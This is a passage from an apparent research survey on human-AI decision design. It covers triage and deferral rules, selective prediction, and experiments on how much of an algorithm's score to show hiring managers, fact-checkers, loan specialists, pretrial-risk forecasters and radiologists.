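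Both mistakes cost the same in the game, so both cutoffs equal 1 / (1 + κ). Applying them to the table gives these rules:

| κ | A | B and C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Silent | Silent | Hire | Silent |
| 1 | Silent | Hire | Hire | Hire |
| About 1.3 to 4 (predictive rule) | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Hire |
| Above about 4 (complementary rule) | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Don't hire |

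The method can find the most successful rule in the experiment only if the designer assumes that people are more than four times as likely to follow a recommendation when it corrects a mistake. The designer could not test this assumption with the control group's records, because that group never saw a recommendation. A more cautious designer would choose the predictive rule, which scored more than five points lower.

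At κ = 1, the rule from the records is also a form of triage, but it differs from the one McLaughlin and Spiess designed by hand because the two rest on different assumptions about people. The hand-designed rule leaves B and C to the participant, because someone who used the role well would get all ten of those applicants right. In the control group, people got only about 77% of them right, while hiring all ten would be right 80% of the time, so the rule from the records makes a recommendation. For type A, the control group was right 69% of the time and "don't hire" would be right only 60% of the time, so the rule makes no recommendation.

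The rule from the records is the safer choice if people keep deciding as they did. But it separates only type A from the rest, so it gives people the same information as the predictive rule. Even a perfect participant could get no more than 84% right with it, compared with 92% for the hand-designed triage rule. The method never produces complementary triage at any value of κ, because whenever it recommends rejecting type A, it also recommends hiring B and C.

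Some of its choices are fragile too. Types B and C have the same mix of good and bad applicants, yet 52% of rejected applicants were good for one type and 58% for the other, a gap that is just noise. At κ = 1 the cutoff is 50%, so another control group of about 120 people could easily have led to no recommendation for type B or E.

### Testing recommendations at random

A company could try several rules and see how people respond, instead of assuming a value for κ. It would assign each case to one of the rules at random, compare the results for each type of applicant, and keep the recommendation that worked best for that type. McLaughlin and Spiess call this an intent-to-treat strategy, after the practice in medical trials of comparing patients by the treatment assigned to them, whether or not they took it.

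When they applied it to their own experiment, the result was "don't hire" for A, silence for B and C, and "hire" for D and E, which is the triage rule. But they had already tested that rule on a separate group, and it scored 78.8%, compared with 81.6% for the complementary rule. The standard errors are 0.8 and 0.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

The strategy fails here because it assumes that people respond to a recommendation the same way whatever rule produced it. In this game, they had good reason to respond differently. When no recommendation appeared, the control group learned nothing about the applicant, but people with the triage rule could infer that the applicant was type B or C. A "hire" for a Communications applicant is always right under the triage rule but right only half the time under the predictive one. Picking the best result for each type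 from different groups therefore combines responses that no single group would give. A company can use such a comparison to find promising rules, but it should then test the chosen rule as a whole.

Responses may also depend on how widely an organisation uses the algorithm. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges whose willingness to follow a recommendation depends on the share of their cases that come with one, their capacity limits and their trust in the tool. If judges behave this way, a trial that provides recommendations in half of the cases could give a wrong estimate of what would happen if every case had one.

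### Triage and learning to defer

Computer scientists have studied the closely related problem of selective automation, which suits organisations that are free to take some decisions away from people. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) treat it as a question of where to spend limited human effort. For each case, they estimate how likely the person and the algorithm each are to be wrong. The algorithm decides the cases where its advantage is greatest, and people spend the time saved on the others.

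They tested this on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to detect damage from diabetes. Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of the images and the algorithm on about 4%, but doctors were more reliable than the algorithm on about 5% of the images. A hospital that compared only average error rates would automate those images too. Dividing the images between doctors and the algorithm lowered the error rate to about 3.5%, partly because the harder images went to more than one doctor.

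Raghu and colleagues could also pick out 44% of the images on which the algorithm made no errors. Sorting the images only by the algorithm's uncertainty, they could still pick out 35%. A hospital that considered a machine's error far worse than a doctor's could therefore still automate a large part of the work. However, the study simulated the division using grades that doctors had already given, so no doctor in it worked through a pile of only the hard images.

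Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train the algorithm from the start to work with a particular person. Their system has a classifier, which predicts the answer, and a rejector, which decides whether to use that prediction or defer to the expert. If all errors are equally bad, the best policy is to defer whenever

expert's chance of being right ≥ classifier's chance of being right

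They treat "defer" as one more possible answer and reward the system for choosing it on training cases where the expert was right. They prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this training leads to the best policy.

Training both parts together matters most when data are scarce, because joint training can focus the classifier on cases that the expert handles badly. In one test, a simulated expert recognised five of ten kinds of object perfectly and guessed at the others. With 2,000 training images, the classifier and expert together were right 70% of the time after joint training, compared with 62% using the method of Raghu and colleagues, which estimates each side's reliability separately. In another test, an average person simulated from real people's labels was right 95.2% of the time alone, compared with 95.1% using the separate method and 96.3% using joint training.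 *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes later extensions to several experts.

A classifier and an expert can also be less fair together than either is alone. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged as hateful or offensive than other tweets were. The gap was 23 percentage points for the classifier alone and 3 points for a simulated expert. When the separate method divided the tweets between them, the gap rose to 45 points.

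Deferral systems are closely related to the hiring game, because both start from records of where unaided people go wrong. But a deferral system carries out its own answers, while a hiring manager can refuse a recommendation. The complementary rule worked because of those refusals, which are not possible in a system that divides cases between person and algorithm.

### When silence changes the person

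Triage, deferral and learning from mistakes all use past decisions to predict how people will decide the cases left to them. There is now direct evidence that people can decide a case differently because it was left to them.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 259 clinicians treated simulated patients with acute respiratory failure. The patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these, and an algorithm scored each condition separately. On the conditions that the algorithm tended to get wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without it and 50% of the time when they saw its mistaken scores. Other clinicians saw a message that the algorithm was deferring to them. The message recovered some of the lost accuracy, but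 clinicians who saw it left significantly more conditions untreated than those working with no algorithm.

The effect was strongest among clinicians who had not used AI in their work before. Everyone in this group had to confirm, before continuing, that a missing score might or might not mean that the algorithm had found the condition, but they still seem to have taken a missing score partly as reassurance. This is a problem for learning from mistakes, which depends on active decisions being no worse than unaided ones. Jabbour and colleagues point out that failing to treat these patients may do more harm than treating them unnecessarily, so a hospital can't judge the withholding of scores by overall accuracy alone.

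The mix of cases people receive can also affect their accuracy. Deferral systems tend to pass on kinds of case that were rare in their training data. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three systems on chest X-rays, about 3% of which came from the rarer class. When the systems deferred 10% of all images, they deferred 38% to 48% of the rare ones. The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images that a system had deferred. People whose images came mostly from one class made more mistakes on that class than people with a balanced set. The researchers suggest that participants expected a more even mix and started to doubt correct answers when the same one kept coming up.

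Withholding a recommendation doesn't always make people's decisions worse. Bondi and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, found that people judged wildlife data more accurately when a message told them the system had deferred but didn't reveal its prediction. The wording and the setting evidently matter, so a designer would have to test them together with the rule.

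Algorithms can also learn when to give advice from data on people's decisions. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) had participants predict the risk posed by defendants and trained a policy to give advice only when the algorithm was likely to be more accurate than the participant's first estimate. The policy was right about whether to give advice in 74% of cases, compared with 42% for always giving it and 53% for never giving it. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) describes a method that also learns which advice a person will accept. It performed well when people were poor judges of advice. A simpler system that always gave advice did better when people accepted exactly the advice that would help them and considering it had no downside.

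### Outcomes that nobody sees

Learning from hiring mistakes requires knowing how rejected applicants would have performed. McLaughlin and Spiess had this information because they invented the applicants, but an employer sees performance only for the people it hires. It can find groups in which its managers hire too many bad workers, and recommend "don't hire" for those groups, but it can't identify the groups in which managers turn away too many good ones.

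A company can make bad recommendations if it assumes that rejected applicants would have done as well as hired applicants with similar files. In the first hiring example, the manager considers applicants with a score of 0.7 and hires the 58 who interview strongly, 84% of whom turn out to be good. If the company assumes the same of the 42 she rejected, it will recommend hiring them, since 84% is above the 60% cutoff. But only half of them would be good, because she rejected them for weak interviews that the company has no record of. If she followed the recommendation, the company would lose €210,000, everything it had gained from using the algorithm.

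The problem is smaller when someone can establish the right answer regardless of what the person decided. For the eye photographs, several doctors discussed each image and agreed on a grade, so Raghu and colleagues could check every decision against it. An employer has no such panel, and although it could hire a few rejected applicants to see how they perform, it would have to accept some bad hires.

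Randomly assigning whole rules lets the company compare them without guessing how the people it didn't hire would have performed. If rejected applicants are worth nothing to the company, it can add up the value of the people hired under each rule and compare the totals. A rule that leads managers to hire good people they would otherwise have missed will then have a higher total. The company has to wait until it knows how the new workers perform, and it needs enough hires under each rule to tell a real difference from luck.

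## Experiments on how much of a score to show

The hiring game compared four rules. A designer with a continuous score has far more options, such as dividing the scale into ranges at any point, hiding any part of it, or letting the algorithm decide the cases in any part of it. Nobody could test every combination, but the August 2026 version of *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* describes a way to compare them using a single experiment. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky show people the exact score on every case and record how often they are right at each score. They use the resulting curve to predict the accuracy of untested designs.

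### One curve for every design

V(x) is the share of cases that people decide correctly when they see a calibrated score x. If the designer shows every score, overall accuracy is the average of V(x) over all cases. If the designer pools several scores into one message, people learn only the average of those scores, and their accuracy on those cases is V at that average.

Estimates from the fact-checking experiment described below show that pooling scores can reduce accuracy. When the score was the probability that a statement was true, people were right about 73% of the time at a score of 0.24, 64% at 0.57 and 79% at 0.81. Given 42 statements with a score of 0.24 and 58 with a score of 0.81, people who see the exact scores would get about 76 of the 100 right, while people who learn only that 57% of the statements are true would get about 64 right. Pooling reduces accuracy here because V is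 convex, which means that the curve lies below a straight line drawn between any two of its points. If V is convex everywhere, full disclosure is the best way to inform people.

Pooling is better where the curve bulges upwards. Suppose people do careful research when the score is 0.5 and get 80% of the cases right, but copy a score of 0.3 or 0.7 and get 70% right. A designer with equal numbers of cases at 0.3 and 0.7 should then pool them, so that people learn only that the average is 0.5 and do the research. The curve may also bulge near the ends of the scale, if people under-respond most to extreme scores. The designer should then pool the very high scores together and, separately, the very low ones.

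The curve also reveals when to automate. Someone who always follows the score is right with probability max(x, 1 − x), which is 90% for a score of 0.9 and also for a score of 0.1. If people who see a score of 0.9 are right only 85% of the time, the organisation gains five percentage points on those cases by letting the algorithm decide. So the rule is to automate wherever

V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

and to leave the other cases to people. A decision-maker who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse than the score, so a curve that falls below max(x, 1 − x) is a sign of under-response.

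All this rests on the assumption that accuracy depends only on the probability a message conveys, not on its wording or on the spread of the scores behind it. For example, "the score is 0.7" must produce the same accuracy as "the score is either 0.5 or 0.9, with equal chances".

The assumption can fail badly when the person and the algorithm have the same information. In an extreme case, the person already knows exactly what the algorithm knows. A message that the score is 0.5 and a message that it is either 0 or 1 both convey a probability of 0.5. With the first message, she is right half the time, because neither she nor the algorithm has any idea of the answer. With the second, she is always right, because she already knows which score it is. The overlap was much smaller in the fact-checking experiment, where the correlation between people's unaided estimates and the algorithm's scores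 was 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones.

### The fact-checking experiment

Participants from Prolific judged whether statements from FEVEROUS were true. FEVEROUS is a database of claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia pages and other annotators checked. Of the statements in the experiment, 65% were true. The score came from GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, working without web access. Each screen contained a statement, a link to a Google search and a slider for the probability that the statement was true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct classification and could win $20 in a lottery that rewarded accurate probabilities. After each statement, they saw the correct answer.

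In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people each saw the exact score for 30 statements. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by copying the score. But they did much better than the score on some statements and much worse on others. At a score of 0.5, where copying would be right half the time, they were right 62% of the time. They beat the score when it was between about 0.33 and 0.69 and did worse than it outside that range. The curve of accuracy against score was close to convex, and a statistical test did not reject convexity.

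The researchers used the curve to choose designs for the second stage:

- **Selective automation with the score:** the algorithm decides statements scored below 0.33 or above 0.69, and people see the exact score on the rest.
- **Selective automation without the score:** the algorithm decides statements scored below about 0.40 or above about 0.67, and people learn only that 57% of the rest are true.
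- **Three levels:** people decide everything and see 0.24, 0.57 or 0.81, the average score in a low, middle or high range.

In September 2024, 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each of these designs, plus eight with full disclosure and eight with no score. Under selective automation, participants saw only the statements left to them, and the researchers combined the participants' accuracy on those with the algorithm's accuracy on the rest.

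| Design | Predicted from first stage | Result in second stage |
|---|---|---|
| People decide, no score | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide, three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide, full disclosure | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Selective automation, no score | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Selective automation, with score | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Full automation | 73.3% | n/a |

When people decide every statement, showing them the score adds 3.4 percentage points. Once the algorithm decides the clear statements, showing the score on the rest adds only 0.2 points, which could be chance. Almost all the benefit of having both a person and an algorithm comes from dividing the statements between them. The curve is nearly flat in the middle, so it makes little difference whether someone knows that a doubtful statement scores 0.45 or 0.6. Showing three levels did as well as showing the exact score for a similar reason.

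Selective automation also saved time. With full disclosure, people spent about 45 seconds on each statement. When the algorithm decided the clear cases, the average across all statements fell to 20 seconds.

A more elaborate system could ask people for their own estimates and combine them with the score statistically. To see how well that might work, the researchers fitted a model to the scores and the answers people gave under full disclosure. The model was right 75.3% of the time, barely better than selective automation but about two percentage points better than full disclosure. An organisation that has to leave every decision to a person can therefore still improve accuracy by using the same information better.

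### Where the predictions missed

People without a score did 1.6 points better than predicted, which violates the key assumption. This is probably because the statements with confident GPT-4o scores were also easier for people. Someone who knows only that 65% of the statements are true faces a mixture of easy and hard ones, while the curve at 0.65 is based only on statements with uncertain scores.

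People with full disclosure in the second stage did 1.2 points worse than those in the first. The design was the same in both stages, so this difference doesn't count against the assumption. The second group judged more statements in total and worked slightly faster, which may explain the drop.

Neither error is large, but together they matter to a designer deciding whether a score is worth buying. The first stage implied that showing the score would add 6.2 points when people decide everything, nearly twice the actual gain. The method was more reliable for choosing among designs. It predicted their ranking correctly except for the order of full disclosure and three levels, which were practically tied in both stages.

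The first-stage curve also predicted accuracy better than a method that treats people's unaided accuracy as fixed, as triage does. Based on decisions made without a score, that method would predict 61% accuracy for the low range of the three-level design and 74% for the high range. Actual accuracy was 73% and 78%, because people responded to the score they saw. The first-stage curve predicted 73% and 79%.

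### Less effort and too much confidence

The loss of effort that Athey and colleagues modelled did occur. In the first stage, people spent about 40% less time on a statement with a score of 1 than on one with a score of 0.5. In the second stage, people reported using outside sources on 69% of statements when they saw no score and 63% with full disclosure.

The effect on what people learned was small. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that, on statements scored below 0.25, disclosure made people's own evidence 2.7 percentage points less likely to point to the right answer. On other statements, it made almost no difference. These changes weren't enough to make the curve bulge, so full disclosure remained the best way to inform people.

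People may under-respond to an algorithm because they give its score too little weight or because they give their own evidence too much. To distinguish between these causes, the researchers estimated how participants combined the score with their own evidence. In a simplified version of the estimate that uses odds, someone who weighs separate pieces of evidence correctly gives each a weight of 1. Participants gave the score too little weight (0.8) and their own evidence too much (1.6).

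For example, a score of 0.8 means the odds are 4 to 1 that a statement is true. A participant then finds evidence that points 3 to 1 the other way. If we ignore the overall share of true statements, the correct odds are now 4 to 3, or a 57% chance. With the participants' weights, the 4 shrinks to about 3 and the 3 grows to almost 6, so the participant puts the chance at 34% and wrongly overrides the score.

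Correcting the excessive weight participants gave their own evidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight they gave the score would have raised it by only 0.1. Their answers showed the same overconfidence, as 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true. Explaining the results by overconfidence assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way, and the researchers hadn't preregistered the analysis. The explanation may also apply only to amateurs, since earlier work found that radiologists distrusted the AI instead.

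If overconfidence is the cause, telling people how good the algorithm is will do little. Seeing the correct answer after every statement did not fix the problem for these participants either. A designer could instead exaggerate the score, for instance by displaying every score of 0.75 or more as 1. The researchers calculated that the best exaggeration would give 74.7% accuracy if people took the displayed scores at face value. Once people learned what the scores really meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below full disclosure, because exaggerating the scores discards information.

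### The cost of leaving every decision to a person

The curve describes people, so it can be combined with scores from a newer algorithm. The researchers did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, on a sample of 5,000 statements:

| Source of the scores | Full automation | People decide everything with the score | Best mix | Share left to people in the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
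| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, people who saw the score did slightly better than full automation. With Sol and web search, they do 3.4 points worse than full automation and 3.7 points worse than the best mix, in which people handle one statement in seven but add only 0.3 points to what Sol achieves alone. Requiring a person to make every final decision would mean about 170 mistakes per 1,000 statements, instead of 133 with the best mix. An organisation has to accept those extra mistakes on this task if the law or its own rules prevent it from automating.

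The researchers didn't show Sol's scores to anyone, so this projection assumes that people would respond to them exactly as they responded to GPT-4o's in 2024. Someone who copied every score would match full automation, so the loss comes entirely from people overriding Sol's scores when they shouldn't. If people trusted a stronger model more, the loss would shrink.

The benchmark is also imperfect, since 12 of the 20 apparent Sol errors that the researchers checked came from a wrong or ambiguous answer in the database. Sol's true accuracy is therefore probably higher than 86.4%, but the same faulty answers affect the figures for people, so it isn't clear whether correcting them would widen or narrow the gap between Sol and people.

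### A loan experiment in which less detail helped

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, found that people could make better decisions when shown less of the score. They recruited 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each judged 60 real applications from the lender Home Credit, whose records showed which loans had been repaid on time. The first ten applications were practice, and the other 50 were divided equally among five conditions. Each correct decision earned 10 cents.

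The specialists saw a short version of each file, with details such as income, time in the current job and three credit scores. The algorithm had all of this information and more. Given its score, a specialist's own impression did not improve the prediction, so the best policy was to follow the score every time.

| What the specialists saw besides the file | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
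| The exact score | 69.8% |
| Whether the score was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether the score was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether the score was above 70% | 66.6% |

Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and following the algorithm 82%. Coarsening the score at a 50% cutoff made the specialists more accurate than full disclosure did, by 4.0 percentage points, or 2.9 after adjusting for differences in the applications. It also saved about three seconds per application. Coarsening at 30% or 70% did no better than full disclosure. Even with the best version, the specialists were eight percentage points less accurate than the algorithm.

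Coarsening can help by making a moderate score more persuasive. Suppose a specialist under-responds to the algorithm by taking the square root of its odds, so that odds of 4 to 1 move her only as much as 2 to 1 should. She thinks an applicant has a 40% chance of repaying, and the score is 60%. She arrives at 45% and rejects the applicant, although the correct estimate is 60%. Now suppose she learns only that the score is above 50%, and that 80% of applicants scoring above 50% repay. She arrives at 57% and approves the loan.

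Showing only "above 50%" makes a very high score less persuasive. If a lender puts an applicant's chances of repaying at 25%, an exact score of 95% raises her estimate to 59%, and she approves the loan. "Above 50%" raises it only to 40%, so she turns down someone who would very probably have repaid. Whether showing the range instead of the exact score helps overall depends on how many applicants fall into each group.

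Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if a specialist misjudges evidence and some mild conditions hold, a designer who knew her impression of an applicant could always improve on full disclosure by telling her only which of two ranges the score falls in. When the designer doesn't know her impression, the best single cutoff is usually close to the one the algorithm would use if it decided alone. A message based on that cutoff amounts to recommending the automation benchmark. That recommendation suits people who have no information of their own to add, but it was a poor one in the hiring game, where participants did.

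The result doesn't show that two ranges are best for everyone. In *Paternalistic Information Design*, Braghieri (2026) proves that coarsening can fully correct a biased reader only if the categories lead her to the right action despite her bias and keep all the information the decision needs. In the loan experiment, "above or below 50%" discarded nothing that mattered, but specialists still overrode it often enough to lose eight points. Braghieri also shows that bias is hardest to correct in the decisions where information is most valuable.

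Specialists also differed in how much they gained. Compared with no AI, the 50% cutoff raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by 2.6, though the groups were small. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing a cutoff for each specialist from past decisions would add another 2.5 points, but they did not test this. In the fact-checking study, the predicted gain from tailoring the design to different groups was at most half a point.

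Coarsening a score can be justified even without bias. Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, models a decision-maker who can pay to have a case reviewed before deciding. Since starting a review has a fixed cost, the advice matters mainly when it changes whether she orders one. The best design may therefore give the same advice for cases on which the algorithm alone would have chosen different actions.

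### Asking first and advising later

A designer can have people give their own estimate before they see the score. Noti and Chen's policy uses this first estimate to determine whether to give advice. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, 1,096 online participants estimated the risk that each of 50 defendants would violate the terms of their pretrial release. Participants could revise an estimate only when the policy gave advice.

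The scores in the table are 1 minus the average squared error, so higher is better. "Perfect timing" used the defendants' actual outcomes to choose when to advise, which no real system could do.

| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | How often they adopted it exactly when it differed from theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | n/a |
| On randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 68% |
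| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
| When the learned policy chose | 0.781 | 74% |
| Perfect timing | 0.825 | 72% |

The learned policy, which gave advice on 37% of cases, did better than always giving advice, while giving advice on random cases did worse. The benefit therefore came from choosing the right cases. The gap between the learned policy and perfect timing shows how much a better policy could still gain.

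Participants also took advice more seriously when they saw less of it, which Noti and Chen call the scarcity effect. In the group with randomly timed advice, people who happened to get advice less often followed it more closely. The correlation was modest, and the study can't separate scarcity from other reasons why acceptance was much lower when advice was constant. *When not to help* (2025) simulates a similar effect, in which too much advice gradually reduces a person's engagement. Well-timed advice led to 91% correct decisions in the simulation, compared with 85% for constant advice, but the loss of engagement was an assumption built into the simulation.

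Without advice, participants gave a risk of zero in about one estimate in ten, and those estimates were more accurate than average. Participants who always saw the algorithm's estimates, which were never zero, almost stopped giving zeros. Those who received selective advice under the learned policy continued to give them.

The improvement was small in absolute terms. About a third of the defendants in the test violated their terms, so predicting a 30% risk for every defendant would have scored about 0.78, as much as participants scored with the learned policy. The algorithm alone scored 0.80. Noti and Chen also report that participants with selective advice beat the algorithm on average absolute error, but on that measure, predicting zero risk for everyone would have beaten both the participants and the algorithm.

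Selective advice also changed the kinds of mistakes people made. If estimates above 30% count as high risk, participants with constant advice wrongly flagged 38% of the defendants who went on to comply, compared with 23% for participants with the learned policy. But those with the learned policy missed 51% of violators, compared with 42% for those with constant advice. A court that cared most about missed violations might prefer constant advice, despite its lower overall score.

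Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, choose when to show information without asking people for a first estimate. They collect decisions on the same cases from people who see the information and people who don't, then predict where showing it will reduce mistakes most. In two user studies, participants did at least as well when this policy chose the cases as when they chose for themselves. But the results suggest that people follow a prediction less when it appears automatically than when they request it, which reduces the benefit of choosing the right cases.

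### Why the studies disagree

The main difference is whether people had useful information beyond the score. Fact-checkers could search the web, and the score helped them judge how much to rely on what they found. Loan specialists had no such information, so every successful attempt to make them follow the score more closely improved their decisions.

The fact-checking data support this explanation. When Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky changed the goal from accuracy to agreement with the algorithm, the curve was no longer convex, and the best design was a two-range signal with its boundary at about 0.52, almost the same as the one that worked for loan specialists. So the two groups may respond to scores in similar ways, and the best design may depend on whether agreement is desirable.

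The method is also less reliable when the person's information overlaps with the algorithm's. A loan specialist who learns only that a score is above 50% can guess from the file whether it is far above, so her accuracy depends on more than the average score behind that message. A curve estimated under full disclosure could therefore give the wrong prediction of her accuracy with a two-range signal.

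The displays also differed. The fact-checkers saw a number even in the three-level design, while the loan specialists saw a message that began with "Yes" or "No", which is easy to read as a recommendation. The same wording didn't help when the cutoff was 30% or 70%, so it can't explain the whole gain. But at those cutoffs "Yes" didn't match the action the algorithm would have chosen, and neither experiment tested the wording separately.

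Noti and Chen's result is compatible with both. Their policy withholds advice based on an estimate the person has already given, which the designs in the other two experiments never used. Knowing that estimate can be valuable when people have to make every decision, as the two-point gap in the fact-checking study suggests. But collecting it takes time, and people might exaggerate their estimates if they know how the system uses them.

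Before choosing a display, an organisation can test whether its staff's judgements add information to the score. Staff judge a sample of cases without seeing the score, and the organisation then checks whether their judgements predict the outcome among cases with the same score. If they do, staff should see the score in some detail. If they don't, a two-range signal split at the algorithm's own cutoff is the better starting point, and automating the decision would lose little accuracy.

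## Experiments with radiologists and recruiters

In an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, seeing an algorithm's scores did not make them more accurate on average (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*). The experiment tested an approach suggested by the fact-checking results, which is to give people the exact score and let them combine it with what they know. Radiologists know things about a patient that an X-ray doesn't show, so they should be able to improve on an algorithm that uses only the image.

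### The radiology experiment

Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and 33 worked for a hospital group in Vietnam. About 60% had used AI tools for radiology before. They read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. The algorithm, CheXpert, had learned from about 224,000 other chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each of several findings, but it doesn't use the patient's history, such as the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

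The researchers varied whether radiologists saw the scores and whether they saw the history, in four conditions. In the largest group, 159 radiologists each read 15 cases under each condition, with different patients each time. The radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings to let them forget the earlier scores. The other 35 read 50 cases without the scores and then again with them. For each finding, radiologists gave a probability and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

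Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to judge every patient. A finding counted as present if the panel's average estimate was above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with the panel. The main results cover two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart.

| What radiologists saw | Average gap from the algorithm's score | Average gap from the panel's answer | Seconds per patient |
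|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 0.212 | 0.226 | 154 |
| X-ray and scores | 0.172 | 0.229 | 160 |
| X-ray and history | 0.211 | 0.217 | 162 |
| X-ray, scores and history | 0.173 | 0.221 | 167 |

Seeing patients' histories reduced the radiologists' errors by 4%, so they had useful information that the algorithm lacked. Seeing the algorithm's scores made no clear difference to their accuracy and slowed them by about 4%. The radiologists did take the scores into account, since their estimates moved almost a fifth closer to them. A lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the result either, because offering a $120 bonus for accuracy had no detectable effect.

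The algorithm distinguished patients with a finding from those without it better than 78% of the radiologists did, and a statistical combination of its scores and a radiologist's estimates would have beaten 86% of them. But when radiologists saw the scores, the gains and losses canceled out on average. Seeing the scores helped when they strongly indicated that a finding was absent, and did harm when they fell in the middle of the scale.

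The algorithm's lead over the radiologists depends on who sets the standard. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the panel with the average opinion of the other participants, the algorithm beat fewer than half of the radiologists. The finding that assistance has no large benefit is more robust, since across the alternative standards they tried, its effect ranged from reducing errors by about 3% to increasing them by about 9%.

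### How radiologists weighed the scores

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the same radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without the scores. They fitted a model that can be written in odds:

final odds = (own odds)^d × (algorithm's evidence)^b

The algorithm's evidence is the factor by which its score raises or lowers the odds from the base rate (the share of all patients who have the finding). Someone who correctly combined two independent pieces of evidence would give each a weight of 1 (d = 1 and b = 1). In the model that fitted best, the radiologists gave their own estimate a weight of 0.88 and the algorithm's evidence a weight of only 0.26.

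Suppose 15% of patients have a certain finding, or odds of 3 to 17. A radiologist reads an X-ray and puts the chance at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The algorithm's score is 50%, or even odds, so its evidence multiplies the base-rate odds by 17/3, or about 5.7. If the two judgements were independent, the correct odds would be 0.25 × 5.7 = 1.42, a 59% chance. With the radiologists' weights of 0.88 on their own odds and 0.26 on the algorithm's evidence, the odds are 0.25^0.88 × 5.7^0.26 = 0.46, a 32% chance.

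This difference can change whether the patient gets a follow-up. The typical radiologist in the experiment treated a needless follow-up as half as bad as a missed finding, which puts the threshold for follow-up at a probability of one in three. With an estimate of 32%, she does not recommend follow-up, although the correct estimate is well above the threshold.

But the two judgements usually aren't independent, because both come from the same image. In the best-fitting model, radiologists ignored this dependence, which is the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues studied. Suppose the same faint shadow leads both the radiologist and the algorithm to estimate a 30% chance of disease. If the algorithm's score reflects nothing that she missed, she should stay at 30% and recommend no follow-up. But if she ignores the overlap, she counts the score as new evidence of disease, because 30%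 is twice the base rate. Her estimate rises to 37%, and she orders a follow-up that the patient doesn't need.

Giving the algorithm too little weight can't explain the harm by itself. A radiologist who made only that mistake would adjust her judgment in the right direction but not far enough, so any decision she changed would improve. Double counting, or treating the score as separate from what she already knows, can push her too far or even in the wrong direction. To test for it, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much each score added to what the radiologist already knew, and compared that with how much it would add if it were separate evidence.

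| Effect of treating the score as separate evidence | Share of assessments | Change in average gap from the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 |

The gains in the first group almost exactly offset the losses in the other two, which matches the average effect of about zero.

The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence for distrust. Radiologists' unaided probabilities did not match how often the panel found each condition. When the researchers corrected for this, the weights were 0.60 for the algorithm and 0.64 for the radiologist's own estimate. With those weights, the radiologist in the first example would reach 54% instead of 32%. So some of what looks like distrust of the algorithm may come from how radiologists use the probability scale. The model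 with double counting still fitted better than the alternatives after the correction.

### Dividing patients between radiologist and algorithm

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case of suspected cloudiness in the lungs. Depending on the score, the case could go to the algorithm, to a radiologist who sees the score, or to a radiologist who doesn't. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and the algorithm's at nothing.

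If a missed finding costs less than about $100, the algorithm should decide almost every case. If it costs far more, radiologists should take part in up to 51% of cases, but in most of those they should not see the algorithm's score. The division of cases with the fewest costly errors would also save $4.90 of radiologist time per patient compared with having unaided radiologists read every case. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI".

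The conclusion depends on the radiologists' mistakes in combining the evidence. If they made none, the best system would show them the score on every case they read. The algorithm would still decide some cases alone to save time, and its share would be about 21% of all cases even if a missed finding cost $10,000.

This resembles the best design for fact-checking, in which the algorithm also decided the clear cases. Showing people the score on the doubtful cases made almost no difference in fact-checking, but it did harm in radiology. A hospital that followed the radiology result would therefore have to hide the scores it had already computed for the doubtful cases.

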